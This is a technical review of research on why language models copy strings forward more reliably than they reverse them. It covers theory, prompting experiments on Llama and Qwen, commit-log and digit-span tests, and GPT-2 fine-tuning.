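The results for rotary encoding are less clear. Rotary models trained directly on copying unique tokens did not copy longer strings perfectly in either direction, so Veitsman and colleagues used retrieval models, which did generalize, to construct the copies.

Forward copying in this way starts with one separator before the string and another after it. The retrieval model looks up the second separator and returns the token that followed the first, which is the first token of the string. The software appends this token to the input and the model looks it up in turn, repeating until it reaches a marker for the end of the string. The left-retrieval model produces backward copies in the same way. The rotary results for unique-token copying that match the theory come from these repeated lookups, not from models trained to copy.

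The chains prove that rotary transformers can copy unique tokens in both directions beyond their training lengths, but not that training on copying produces such a transformer. We can't tell from the theorem whether rotary encoding itself is the cause, because Huang and colleagues proved it only for transformers with absolute position encodings or none.

One possible explanation is that a rotary model trained on copying learns to rely partly on distance. The distance in a forward copy equals the length of the string, so a model could learn the distances for lengths up to 50 and then fail at 51. Distance is less useful in retrieval training because the distance from the query token to its earlier occurrence varies even among strings of the same length. Inserting a random amount of filler between the original and the copy during training would test this explanation, since distance would no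 longer indicate which token to copy. If rotary models then generalized to longer strings, reliance on distance would be the likely cause of the original failure.

The failure may also be smaller than it sounds, because copying a whole string correctly is a strict test. A model that retrieves each token correctly 99 percent of the time would copy only about 37 percent of 100-token strings without a mistake.

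This uncertainty matters because the pretrained models with the clearest gap between forward and backward copying use rotary encoding. In the rotary experiments, direct training fell short in both directions, so they don't suggest that backward copying is harder. But they are weaker evidence of equal difficulty than the experiments with absolute positions.

### Comparisons at a fixed length

Other tests of models trained from scratch include both directions but don't measure length generalization. For *Tasklets*, Zuhri and colleagues trained 24 kinds of network to copy and reverse strings of 128 tokens, and tested them at the same length. Their standard transformer used rotary encoding and had two layers, two heads per layer and 168,768 parameters. They trained it on 100,000 examples for each task and tested it on 3,000, counting an answer as correct only if all 128 tokens were right.

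Standard transformers did better on the copying tasks than most of the recurrent networks, which compress all their input into a fixed-size memory. Some newer recurrent designs that can overwrite outdated entries in this memory also did well. Zuhri and colleagues discuss forward and backward copying as one capability and draw conclusions about the kinds of network rather than the two directions.

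Their setup would in any case favour forward copying. Because every string has 128 tokens, a rotary head that always attends 128 positions back can solve the forward task without matching any tokens, whereas no fixed distance works for the backward task. If a transformer did better at forward copying in this test, the fixed length could be the cause rather than a difference between induction and anti-induction.

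The test is also easier than producing a copy unaided. The networks predict all 128 tokens in a single pass, each with the correct copy up to that point already in the input, so one mistake can't cause the next. Each result is the best of three learning rates with a single random seed, which makes small differences between tasks hard to interpret.

### The dispute over RASP-L

*Beyond Memorization* (Cheng, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Washington, tests and challenges the RASP-L conjecture, which Huang and colleagues set out to formalize. The conjecture is that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs if the task has a short program in RASP-L, another restricted version of RASP.

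Earlier tests of the conjecture used a few hand-designed tasks. Cheng used software to combine RASP-L operations into 1,382 tasks and selected 137 of them for training. For each of these, Cheng trained a six-layer transformer from scratch on 10,000 examples, with binary strings as inputs. The models were almost perfect on lengths seen in training and scored close to zero on longer strings. Cheng concluded that the results do not support the conjecture.

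The thesis is inconsistent about which lengths appeared in training. It describes the training strings as 21 to 30 symbols long, but discusses the results as though training had stopped at 20. This inconsistency doesn't explain the failures at 41 to 50 and 91 to 100 symbols, because those lengths lie outside both ranges.

Some of the models had learned the task but didn't stop at the right length. In one task, the model had to find the most frequent symbol in the input and write it once for every input symbol. It got none of the longer examples right. When Cheng fixed the output at the correct length, accuracy rose to 93 percent for inputs of 41 to 50 symbols and 90 percent for inputs of 91 to 100. Cheng estimates that 13 percent of the cases were of this kind. Fixing the length didn't correct the rest.

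A more general objection is that Cheng's programs describe a different computation from the one the models had to perform. Each program converts a whole input string into a whole output string, while the conjecture is about programs that predict the next token. The difference matters even for the simplest task, returning the input unchanged. A program that does this is about as short as a program can be, but a language model has to write the output after the input, one token at a time, which is forward copying. With only two symbols, any string of three or more must repeat one of them, and Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can copy arbitrary strings. Their theory therefore predicts failure on this task.

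Cheng acknowledges that the programs do not work by next-token prediction, and explains that automatically writing versions that do was not feasible. The code listed in the thesis also departs from RASP-L because its operation for comparing positions includes later positions, which the causal mask would hide. Some of the 137 tasks may therefore lack the short causal program that the conjecture requires.

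Cheng tried to help the models handle repeated tokens by inserting unique words into the strings as landmarks. This method had worked for other researchers on arithmetic, but it made no difference here. Repeated tokens may therefore not be the whole explanation, although Cheng notes that the earlier researchers fine-tuned pretrained models rather than training from scratch.

Cheng also used the same training settings for all tasks, while Huang and colleagues and Veitsman and colleagues searched for settings that worked on strings somewhat longer than the training strings. Some of Cheng's failed models might have succeeded with more tuning. But a theory of what transformers tend to learn is less useful if its predictions hold only after such a search.

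Cheng's thesis gives good reason to doubt that the existence of a short program, in whatever form, is enough to predict success on a new task. It matters less for forward and backward copying, because Cheng did not compare the two directions and Veitsman and colleagues tested the relevant tasks directly.

### Why equal difficulty doesn't mean equal speed

Even if the theory is right about all ten tasks, a model could learn one direction much faster than the other. The theorem guarantees success once the training inputs are long enough, but it doesn't specify the length required. It also assumes that training uses the correct answer for every input up to a given length and finds a nearly simplest solution. Real training uses a sample of inputs and changes the parameters in small steps, and Huang and colleagues leave this process to future work.

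*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can take the size of an unknown C-RASP program and compute a training length that is always sufficient to learn it. This holds even for programs that correspond to two-layer transformers.

The proof relies on the theorem that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations has a solution in whole numbers. A C-RASP program can treat the number of x's in a string as the value of a variable x. It can check that x + y = z by comparing counts, and it can check multiplication by requiring the string to contain repeated blocks of equal size. So for any system of polynomial equations, there is a program that accepts some string exactly when the system has a solution. If a sufficient training length were computable, an algorithm could decide whether the system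 has a solution by checking whether the program accepts any string up to that length. Since no such algorithm exists, no such length is computable.

Yang and colleagues also studied transformers that round numbers inside attention as well as outside it. A sufficient training length can be computed for these transformers, but it can grow exponentially with their size. Both results describe the worst case among all programs of a given size. They don't imply that retrieval needs very long training strings, and the small models did well after training on strings of at most 50 tokens. But they show that knowing a program exists, or even how large it is, can leave the amount of training needed highly uncertain.

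The from-scratch experiments don't show whether one direction is learned faster either, because the results are accuracies at the end of training. If a model needed 2,000 steps to learn forward copying and 20,000 to learn backward copying, accuracy could still reach 100 percent in both directions within the 30,000-step limit.

These experiments also provide enough training in each direction, since every training example for backward copying requires the model to copy backward. Pretraining may provide too little training in backward copying if forward copying helps predict ordinary text far more often, so a gap can arise even if both directions are equally easy to learn. Fine-tuning supplies the missing training, and in GPT-2 it largely removed the gap on the tasks that Veitsman and colleagues tested.

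## Prompting Llama and Qwen to copy in both directions

Small transformers trained on one task at a time did equally well in both directions. When Veitsman and colleagues prompted eight pretrained language models with the same tasks, all eight were more accurate at forward copying than backward copying, and at right retrieval than left retrieval. The gap was smaller in larger and instruction-tuned models, but it remained in all of them.

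The theory also failed to predict which tasks would be hard for these models. They still copied forward nearly perfectly when tokens repeated, although no C-RASP program exists for that task, but did badly at retrieval from the first occurrence, which does have a program.

### The models and the test strings

The experiments used two model families that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7 and 32 billion). They included two versions of each size, a base model that had only been pretrained and an instruction-tuned one.

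Veitsman and colleagues generated 1,500 test strings at each length of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 characters, and used three random seeds. With 1,500 strings, an accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the choice of strings is unlikely to account for a difference of more than a few points.

They stopped at 50 characters because the tasks with unique tokens could use only 62 symbols, the upper- and lowercase letters and the ten digits.

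All four retrieval tasks with a repeated query token used the same strings, so their scores can be fairly compared between first and last occurrences and between right and left.

### The prompts

Each copying prompt began with five worked examples, each made up of a string of five characters, a colon and the answer. One forward example in the paper is "r m a j s : r m a j s". The prompt ended with the test string and a colon, and the model had to continue from there.

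Retrieval lines also named a query token. In the prompts with a plain rule, a line had the form "K R Q M|Q: M", where the bar separates the string from the query and M is the answer for right retrieval. The prompts came in several styles:

| Style | Tasks | What the prompt added to the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | copying and retrieval | nothing |
| Plain rule | copying and retrieval | one sentence in English |
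| Hint | copying | the same rule, phrased as a remark about the examples |
| Plain rule, explained | retrieval | the sentence and one example worked through in words |
| Mathematical rule | retrieval | a formula for the position of the answer |
| Mathematical rule, explained | retrieval | the formula and one example worked through in words |

For backward copying, the plain rule was "The output is the input sequence written in reverse order." The hint began with "In every example the output", which makes it less of a command. The wording of each prompt was the same whether or not tokens repeated.

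In the mathematical rule, the tokens are x₁ to xₙ, the query is the last token, and q₁ is the position where the query first occurs. Right retrieval returns the token at position q₁ + 1, and left retrieval returns the token at q₁ − 1. The two formulas differ only in the plus or minus sign, so neither is noticeably harder to read.

Retrieval prompts also varied in whether they had a separator before the query and whether the worked examples were as long as the test string or shorter. Combined with the five styles, these options made 20 different prompts. In the styles that explained an example, the explanation took one of the five example slots.

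In early trials, the instruction-tuned models tended to write a program to solve the task instead of solving it themselves. Veitsman and colleagues therefore told them to work carefully, do the task themselves and never generate code. They also told the models to put the answer between two tags so that software could find it.

### Accuracy by task

The paper presents the accuracies as charts, without a table of values, and describes the main patterns in words:

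| Task | Right or forward | Left or backward |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, unique query token | fairly good | lower |
| Retrieval, first occurrence | poor | lower |
| Retrieval, last occurrence | poor | lower |
| Copying, unique tokens | nearly perfect | lower |
| Copying, repeated tokens | nearly perfect | lower |

Every model did better at right retrieval than at left retrieval, at every length. For the smaller models and the instruction-tuned ones, the charts show results from the prompts that worked best for each task, so left retrieval did worse even with its own best prompts.

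Prompt style strongly affected retrieval. Prompts with only examples usually performed worst, and the best prompts combined the mathematical rule, a worked explanation, a separator and short examples. For copying, prompt style made almost no difference. Examples alone were enough for high accuracy, especially in the forward direction, although instructions helped somewhat, most of all for the instruction-tuned Qwen models.

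### Why copying was easier than retrieval

Models copied 50 tokens more reliably than they retrieved one, perhaps partly because copying examples contain more information about the task. Five copying examples with five-character answers provide 25 correct output tokens, while five retrieval examples provide only five.

The layout of the prompts may also contribute. In a line like "K R Q M|Q: M", the model predicts the answer from the colon, so to find the token to the right of Q, it has to look up the token before the current one. The later head's query therefore has to use the Q stored at the colon. In copying, the model predicts only the first token of the answer from a colon. After that, the token to look up is the latest one.

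These explanations are untested. They might explain why the models did worse on retrieval in general, but they don't explain the difference between right and left, because they apply equally to both directions.

### Repeated tokens and first occurrences

The near-perfect forward copies of strings with repeated tokens are compatible with the theory, because at 50 tokens a model can usually resolve the ambiguity by comparing a few recent tokens. A string of 50 random digits contains about 11 pairs of places where the preceding two digits are the same, but only about one pair where the preceding three are. With all 62 letters and digits, two preceding tokens are nearly always enough. Strings of two symbols, like those that leading models fail on at greater lengths, have far more repetition.

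Veitsman and colleagues suggest that ordinary text, which often repeats phrases made of common words, could lead a model to develop special circuits for copying repeated tokens. A head that matches several recent tokens at once would be one example. This experiment measured only accuracy, so it can't show whether the models used such a head.

The poor results on first occurrences may arise because pretraining on ordinary text rarely requires this task. Small transformers learned it when they trained on it directly. If a name has appeared five times in an article, its first appearance is not obviously the best guide to what comes next, so pretraining does little to teach a model to ignore the other four.

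*Beyond Semantics* (2025) examined what seven open models predict after a token that has already occurred several times. The models favoured the tokens that had followed its earlier occurrences, most strongly for occurrences near the start or end of the input. This preference may help when a task requires the token after the first or last occurrence, but the model may also have to overcome its preference for the token after the other.

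The seven models included state-space models, a kind of recurrent network, which showed similar preferences to the transformers. A pure state-space model has no attention heads, so a preference for what came next can't depend on induction heads alone. It could come from training, since both kinds of model learn to predict the next token. But *Beyond Semantics* measured what models predict by default, not how accurately they can return a left neighbour when asked to.

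### How small errors add up in a copy

A small difference between the directions at each step can become a large one over a whole string. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, it copies all n tokens correctly with probability pⁿ. This gives the following results for two invented values of p:

| Accuracy per token | Whole string correct, 10 tokens | 30 tokens | 50 tokens |
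|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 61% |
| 97% | 74% | 40% | 22% |

A difference of two percentage points in per-token accuracy can become a difference of 39 points over 50 tokens. A model that reversed only 22 percent of such strings could still be choosing the right left neighbour 97 percent of the time, so a low score on whole strings doesn't necessarily mean that a model can barely reverse. If the score counts whole strings, a model that copies 99 percent of 50-token strings forward without a mistake can make only about one error in 5,000 tokens.

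The calculation applies if a copy counted as correct only when every token was right. Veitsman and colleagues don't define accuracy for the copying tasks, but elsewhere in the paper they refer to "exact copying accuracy", which suggests that they scored copies this way. If they had instead scored each token separately, the accuracies would not shrink as calculated.

Scoring each token separately can still magnify a single mistake. Suppose a model reverses K R Q M but skips Q and writes M R K. The tokens it wrote are in the right order, but only the first matches when the output is compared position by position with M Q R K.

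Errors in real copies are also unlikely to be independent, because some strings are harder than others and a wrong token becomes part of the input for the next step. If mistakes cluster in a few difficult strings, the share of fully correct strings will be higher than in the table.

Compounding can therefore make the copying gap look larger, but only if the two directions already differ in accuracy per token. Retrieval provides evidence that they do, because left retrieval was less accurate than right retrieval even though each answer was a single token, so errors could not compound.

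### Identifying the task and carrying it out

A model can fail at reversal because it doesn't identify the task and instead copies the string forward or does something else. It can also identify the task but make mistakes while carrying it out. A clearer prompt can help with the first problem but may not help with the second.

The gap appears even in prompts that contain only examples, so the wording of the instructions can't fully explain it. But the model still has to infer the task from those examples, and it might recognize a forward pattern more readily if it saw far more forward copying than reversal in training.

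For copying, this inference should be easy, because one example with five different letters already rules out forward copying and shows the order of the answer. Adding a sentence that stated the rule changed the copying scores very little, and it should have helped more if the models had often been unsure what to do. Most errors in backward copying are therefore more likely to be failures to carry out the task, although instructions did help the Qwen models, which suggests that they sometimes had trouble identifying it.

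The programs that the instruction-tuned models wrote in early trials give this reading some support, because a model that responds to a request for reversal with code for reversing a string has identified the task. But Veitsman and colleagues mention this behavior only in passing and don't report how often the programs were correct.

In retrieval, more of the errors probably come from failing to identify the task. A single example can fit several rules. If the string is K R Q M, the query is R and the answer is K, the rule might be to return the left neighbour or to return the first token. More examples rule out most such alternatives, but repeated tokens add new ones. The string q 5 0 0 0 8 b 6 v 5 0 3, which Veitsman and colleagues print as a sample from their later fine-tuning data, has a 5 to the left of both the first 0 and the last. If it were used as a worked example with the query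 0, the answer 5 would not show whether the rule uses the first 0 or the last.

This would explain why stating the rule improved retrieval so much. It doesn't explain why the gap between directions remained in the prompts with a formula and an explanation, since the right and left versions of those prompts specify the answer equally precisely. A model could misread a formula with a minus sign more often than one with a plus sign, but a simpler explanation is that the models have more trouble finding the left neighbour.

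Analysing the wrong answers could settle more of this. A model that has mistaken reversal for forward copying will begin its answer with K instead of M. One that begins with M and goes wrong halfway has identified the task but failed to complete it. Researchers could also sort the wrong answers in left retrieval into tokens immediately to the right of the query, neighbours of the wrong occurrence and unrelated tokens. Many errors of the first kind would suggest either that the model had the direction wrong or that its induction heads had outweighed the anti-induction circuit.

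### Is the ability latent?

Veitsman and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that pretrained models have a latent ability to copy backward and retrieve left neighbours. They think this ability is hard to elicit with prompts, but fine-tuning brings it out. Alternatively, pretraining may leave the ability weak or incomplete, so that further training has to build the missing part.

The models have some ability to reverse strings before any fine-tuning. Ten different characters can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, so a model that reverses such a string correctly hasn't done so by luck.

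The strongest support for calling the ability latent comes from the retrieval prompts. The same model did much better on the same strings with a good prompt than with examples alone, so at least some of its earlier failures must have come from the prompt. But good prompts helped with retrieval in general, which doesn't show that the model has more latent ability for left retrieval than for right retrieval.

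Backward copying fits the idea less well. If a model could reverse strings reliably and only needed the right prompt, its accuracy should vary with the prompt, but it hardly varied across the three styles. Three styles are a small sample, and a better one might exist, but we would also expect this result if the model had a limited ability to reverse strings and used it fully each time.

The improvement in instruction-tuned models has two possible explanations. Instruction tuning teaches models to do what a prompt asks, which should help elicit an existing ability. Its training data may also include requests to reverse words or lists, which would provide direct practice. The improvement with size is also ambiguous, because a larger model may be better at identifying the task, carrying it out, or both.

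The GPT-2 fine-tuning result shows that a pretrained transformer can gain the missing accuracy in backward copying. The model may still have lacked this ability before fine-tuning, because tens of thousands of training examples can strengthen a weak circuit as well as reveal a strong one. A better test would be to fine-tune on very few examples, or change only a handful of parameters, and see how quickly backward copying improves. Rapid improvement would suggest that the model already had the ability, while slow improvement would suggest that it still had to learn it.

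"Latent" and "weak" can also describe the same anti-induction circuit. The circuit could be present in the parameters and promote the correct token, but too weakly to beat the alternatives, so the model would make errors. On this reading, which best fits the prompting results for backward copying, the models mostly identify the task correctly but perform it with a less reliable mechanism than they have for forward copying.

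### Limits of the experiment

The models date from 2024 and belong to only two families. Veitsman and colleagues didn't test closed commercial models or recurrent models. They also didn't examine the pretraining data, so their proposal that induction is the more natural task remains a hypothesis about what the models saw in training.

Fifty tokens is short for a language model, so we can't assume these results hold for a page of text. Forward copying in particular may not stay near-perfect, because longer strings with repeated tokens are more ambiguous.

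All the copying prompts used five-token examples, so the models had to apply the pattern to strings up to ten times longer. In retrieval, short examples worked better than long ones, so the difference in length did no obvious harm there. It could matter more in copying, where a longer string also requires a longer answer. The experiment didn't test whether longer examples would have helped backward copying more than forward copying.

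The gap may well be smaller in newer models, because it narrowed with size and instruction tuning within both families. *Beyond Semantics* offers little evidence on this, because it tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B along with other models of about the same age, and it measured preferences instead of accuracy. A direct test would be to give current models the same strings and prompts and record accuracy per token and per string.

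## Copying and reversing realistic text

Because few people need a model to reverse random letters, Veitsman and colleagues added two tasks closer to real use: reordering a software project's change log and copying long paragraphs of placeholder text. Reordering the change log produced the same gap between forward and backward order as the random strings. Models also made errors when copying the placeholder text forward, but these have a different cause.

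### Reordering a commit log

Programmers often use Git to store a project's history as a series of saved changes, called commits. A Git log lists the newest commit first. To undo several commits, a programmer reverts them from newest to oldest, which is the order of the log. To apply the same commits to another version of the software, which Git calls cherry-picking, the programmer needs them from oldest to newest.

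Veitsman and colleagues generated 18,000 artificial logs of 10, 15, 20 or 25 commits. Each line had a random seven-character code, called a hash, and a short message built from 12 verbs and 10 parts of a program. An invented log of three commits shows the two answers:

| Log | Answer for reverting | Answer for cherry-picking |
|---|---|---|
| 4e1a9c7 fix login | 4e1a9c7 fix login | 90d2f6b update cache |
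| b83c05e remove parser | b83c05e remove parser | b83c05e remove parser |
| 90d2f6b update cache | 90d2f6b update cache | 4e1a9c7 fix login |

The prompt stated which order to use and included up to three worked examples with six commits each. The Llama models were almost perfect at listing the commits for reverting, but less accurate at listing them for cherry-picking.

The Qwen2.5 models scored 10 percent or less, even on logs of five commits, so Veitsman and colleagues left them out of the results. They attribute the failure to difficulty with reversing lists, because accuracy fell further as the logs got longer. But they don't give separate Qwen scores for forward and reverse order. The same models copied random strings forward almost perfectly, so if they also failed to list commits in forward order, the prompt or the required output format is a more likely cause.

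The Llama result also has more than one possible explanation. A model that ignored the instruction and copied the log would get every answer for reverting right and every answer for cherry-picking wrong. The worked examples should have made this less common, but it may still account for some of the lost accuracy.

The model reverses the order of the lines here but keeps the tokens within each line in their original order, so it has to copy forward within a line and step backward between lines. In a log of 25 commits, it chooses the next line only 25 times, and everything else is forward copying.

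The anti-induction circuit can't make the backward step by itself. It would return the token before b83c05e in the log, which is a line break, but the model needs the start of the line above. After the model has written "b83c05e remove parser" for cherry-picking, induction would continue to the next line in the log, 90d2f6b, which the model has already listed. The model still needs induction to complete each line. Switching between induction and anti-induction may cause some of the errors, although nobody has tested this. The commit logs show that the direction gap extends to larger units of text, but they don't show that weak anti-induction heads cause it there.

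The theory doesn't predict the gap. Veitsman and colleagues state in an appendix that reversing a list of words or lines is expressible in C-RASP, but the proof below that statement correctly shows the opposite. If every line is one token long, reversing the lines is the same as backward copying with repeated tokens. No C-RASP program can do that, so none can reverse arbitrary lists. Copying an arbitrary list forward is impossible in C-RASP for the same reason. Commit logs are an easier case because there are about 268 million possible hashes, so lines almost never repeat. The proof doesn't rule out a program for lists of this kind.

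### Copying placeholder text

Veitsman and colleagues generated 1,500 paragraphs in the style of *lorem ipsum*, the meaningless scrambled Latin that designers use as placeholder text. Each paragraph had 45 sentences and was cut off at 500 tokens. They shuffled the words within sentences and sometimes repeated words or whole sentences. As a result, meaning didn't help predict the next word, and many words were followed by different words in different places.

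In a check of the prompts before the test, even the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters copied passages of about 500 tokens from research papers published in April 2025 without a mistake. The same models made mistakes when copying the placeholder text, so length alone doesn't explain the errors.

Veitsman and colleagues called a token ambiguous if different tokens followed it in different parts of the paragraph. They used software to align each copy with its original and find where each stretch of errors began. Almost every stretch began at an ambiguous token. One sentence in their appendix traces the errors to "unambiguous" tokens, but this must be a slip, since the main text, the chart and the worked example all show the opposite.

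In that example, the original ended with "dolorem tempora magnam" and a full stop. The model copied these words correctly, but then continued with "velit neque" and repeated the last sentence before it stopped. Earlier in the paragraph, "velit" followed "magnam", so the model had apparently jumped from the last "magnam" to the text after an earlier one. This one error added 14 tokens to the copy.

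The concentration of errors at ambiguous tokens is less striking than it first appears, because these tokens could fill most of a paragraph. An average paragraph contained about 32 different ambiguous tokens and 40 unambiguous ones, but an ambiguous token must occur at least twice, while an unambiguous one may occur only once. If ambiguous tokens do fill most positions, most errors would begin at them even if errors were spread at random. A better baseline would be the share of all positions that hold an ambiguous token.

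Veitsman and colleagues also looked only at copies of roughly the right length, because users are least likely to notice mistakes in these. Their analysis therefore shows where such errors begin but gives little evidence of how often models make them.

These errors reflect a limit on forward copying when tokens repeat, consistent with the proof that no C-RASP program can do that task. They are separate from the gap between forward and backward copying, because repeated tokens make backward copying ambiguous too.

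### When the correct answer is improbable

Reversing real words is also harder when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to restore sentences whose words had been put in reverse order. It was right 97 percent of the time when the original sentence was probable, but only 53 percent of the time when it was improbable.

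Their explanation is that training on next-token prediction biases a model toward probable text, even in tasks where only the input should matter. The bias also affects tasks other than reversal. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list with 97 percent accuracy when the answer was 30 but 17 percent when it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

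This bias would make ordinary sentences a poor test of direction. "The dog ate my lunch" is a normal sentence, but its reversal, "lunch my ate dog the", is very improbable. If a model did worse at producing the reversal, we couldn't tell whether the cause was the direction or the strange output. Random strings avoid this problem because reversing them doesn't make them less probable. The bias toward probable text therefore can't explain the gap that Veitsman and colleagues found with random characters. It probably doesn't explain the commit log results either, because the hashes are random and the lines stay intact in both orders.

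McCoy and colleagues also found that models do better at common tasks than at rare variants of them, such as sorting words into reverse alphabetical order. Task frequency is a more promising explanation of the direction gap, since ordinary text probably contains far more repetition than reversal. It is compatible with the induction-head explanation, which describes how frequent practice could produce a stronger mechanism. But their experiments did not include copying and reversing as a pair of common and rare tasks.

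McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before it answers. o1-preview did much better than its predecessors on many tasks, but its accuracy at reversing word lists still depended on how probable the answer was. It also tended to write more reasoning when the answer was improbable. The 2024 accuracies don't carry over to current models, but the results show that written reasoning can reduce the bias toward probable answers without removing it.

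### Digit lists in newer models

Psychologists have long asked people to repeat a list of digits forward or backward, and several groups have recently given the same test to language models. Digits work well for comparing the two directions because no order is much more probable than another.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, tested six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families. They used lists of 7 to 50 digits and 30 versions of the prompt, and the models had to answer without written reasoning. All six repeated the lists almost perfectly at every length. Most could reverse only about 11 to 20 digits reliably, although Llama 3.1 70B did exceptionally well. People typically manage about seven digits forward and five backward.

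A list of more than ten digits must repeat at least one, so these tests are closest to copying with repeated tokens. The near-perfect forward scores agree with the results on random strings of up to 50 characters. They also suggest that repetition alone does not explain the backward errors, since the forward lists were just as repetitive.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 54 open models with between 0.36 and 141 billion parameters. On average, the models were 42 percentage points more accurate forward than backward, compared with 5 points for people. The models repeated nine-digit lists with 75 percent accuracy, against 33 percent for people, but reversed lists of only three digits with 61 percent accuracy, against 96 percent for people.

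The poor scores on three-digit lists suggest that some models failed to follow the instruction, since a list that short is easy to reverse. The average also gives small models the same weight as large ones. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the forward advantage was only about 20 points, and in four of them it was no larger than in people. The gap persists in a 2026 collection of models, but it is much less common among the larger ones.

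Comparing the models with people is less informative than comparing the two directions. The human test adjusted list length to each person's performance, which tends to keep accuracy similar in both directions and probably made the human gap look smaller. People also had to remember the digits, while the models could still read them in the prompt. As Hou and colleagues point out, the scores therefore don't measure the models' memory capacity. The models' difficulty is in reversing digits that they can still attend to.

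Neither group tested closed commercial models, and only three of the 54 models in the 2026 comparison wrote out their reasoning before answering. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how accurately the leading commercial systems reverse lists, especially when they can reason at length or run code.

### Reversing the letters of a word

Asking a model to spell "table" backward is a different task from asking it to reverse the tokens t a b l e. If "table" is a single token, the model has to recall the spelling from its weights and then reverse the letters. It must also write "elbat" using tokens in its vocabulary, perhaps "el" followed by "bat". An anti-induction circuit can't do this alone, because the letters of "table" aren't separate tokens that it can retrieve as left neighbours.

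*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that letters hidden inside tokens cause errors. It tested eight open models on tasks such as counting the letters in a string or deciding whether it was a palindrome, using both English words and random letters. In five of the six tasks, the two kinds of string had the same distribution of lengths. Random strings were easier than English words in 23 of the 25 comparisons with a clear difference, probably because their tokens hid fewer letters: a random token contained 1.9 characters on average, and an English one about 3.2. None of the tasks was reversal, but reversing a word also requires access to its letters.

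Access to a word's letters isn't enough for a model to reverse it, however. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) tested models whose starting vectors for each token included information about its spelling. The added information improved letter recognition and counting, but models with and without it scored 0 percent when asked to reverse 100 words of four to ten letters. This fits the idea that reversal requires a skill beyond identifying the letters. Because both scores were zero, the test can't show whether the added information brought the model any closer to a correct answer.

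Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to spell words backward, using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The model improved, and it learned faster when training began with three-letter words and moved on to longer ones as its accuracy rose. The experiment doesn't show whether the model became better at recalling spellings, at reversing letters, or at both.

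A simpler remedy is to have the model spell out the word first, writing "t a b l e" before "e l b a t". Once the letters are separate tokens in the context, the model can reverse the word by reversing tokens. *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (2025) develops this approach for deleting, inserting and replacing letters. *SubTokenTest* (2026), a benchmark of practical tasks that depend on the letters inside tokens, describes such prompts as effective but notes that models built without tokens still struggle with letters. Spelling out the word removes only the difficulty that tokenization adds, and the model still has to reverse the letters.

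### Written steps and tools

Written steps can also get around the difficulty of reversal itself. Suppose a model first numbers the items of K R Q M:

1 K, 2 R, 3 Q, 4 M

It can then count down and look up the item that follows each number:

4 M, 3 Q, 2 R, 1 K

Finally, the model copies the items without their numbers and gets M Q R K. After it writes 3 in the second list, the correct next token is the one that followed 3 in the first, so an induction head can supply it by right retrieval. The only backward step left is counting down from 4 to 3. Induction doesn't help with that step, because the number after M, Q or R in the first list is never the number that should follow it in the second. But counting down is a familiar pattern that depends only on the last number.

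Numbering also solves the problem of repeated tokens. In K R Q M R T, the two Rs become 2 R and 5 R, so each number is followed by only one item. However, numbering makes the answer longer. If each number is one token, a list of 50 items requires 100 tokens for each of the two numbered lists and 50 for the final answer, for a total of 250 tokens instead of 50.

A model can look up a position only if its number appears in the text. Larni and colleagues asked models to extract the characters between two given positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. With four worked examples, the best model was exactly right in only 6.75 percent of cases. The positions weren't marked in the document, so the model had to count hundreds of characters.

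More reasoning can lower accuracy, since each extra step is another chance for error. Larni and colleagues compared models with their reasoning mode on and off. On palindromes, which read the same in both directions, Qwen3.6 27B scored 95.2 percent without reasoning and 88.6 percent with it. Gemma 4 31B did about equally well either way on the easier tasks, while DeepSeek-R1 32B benefited from reasoning on several. The comparison tested reasoning in general, and the models may not have used a method like numbering.

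A model that can run code can reverse a string more reliably by writing a one-line program to do it. This also avoids the problem of hidden letters, because a programming language treats "table" as five characters even if the model wrote it as one token. McCoy and colleagues suggest adding components that run Python code because such components aren't biased toward probable text.

The instruction-tuned models that Veitsman and colleagues tested wrote programs of this kind until the researchers told them not to. The direction gap in these models therefore reflects how they perform without such programs, and a user whose model can run code may never encounter it.

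Code removes the need for backward copying, but the model may still have to copy the text forward into the program. With a long, repetitive text, it could make the same kind of error as in the placeholder paragraphs, and the program would then reverse the wrong text. Having the program read the original directly is safer. For a commit log, the model can run "git log --reverse", which lists commits from oldest to newest, without copying any hashes. Veitsman and colleagues likewise suggest copy-and-paste tools for long strings without meaning, such as DNA sequences.

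Numbering the items or using code doesn't change the model's parameters, so the anti-induction circuit stays as weak as before. The model will show the same gap between copying and reversing the next time it has to reverse a list directly.

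## Fine-tuning GPT-2 and removing the copying circuits

Fine-tuning can strengthen the anti-induction circuit itself, which a better prompt cannot do. When Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the copying and retrieval tasks, the gap between the forward and backward directions largely disappeared. They also disabled each circuit in turn and found that forward copying depends on the induction circuit and backward copying on the anti-induction circuit. Other groups have seen similar effects after removing induction heads from other models, but they tested only the forward direction.

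### Training GPT-2 on each task

The experiment used GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and absolute position encoding. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each of the ten tasks, in steps of 64 strings:

| Tasks | Training strings per task | Passes through the strings | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, unique query token | 45,000 | 30 | about 21,000 |
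| Retrieval, first or last occurrence | 100,000 | 15 | about 23,000 |
| Copying, unique or repeated tokens | 50,000 | 15 | about 12,000 |

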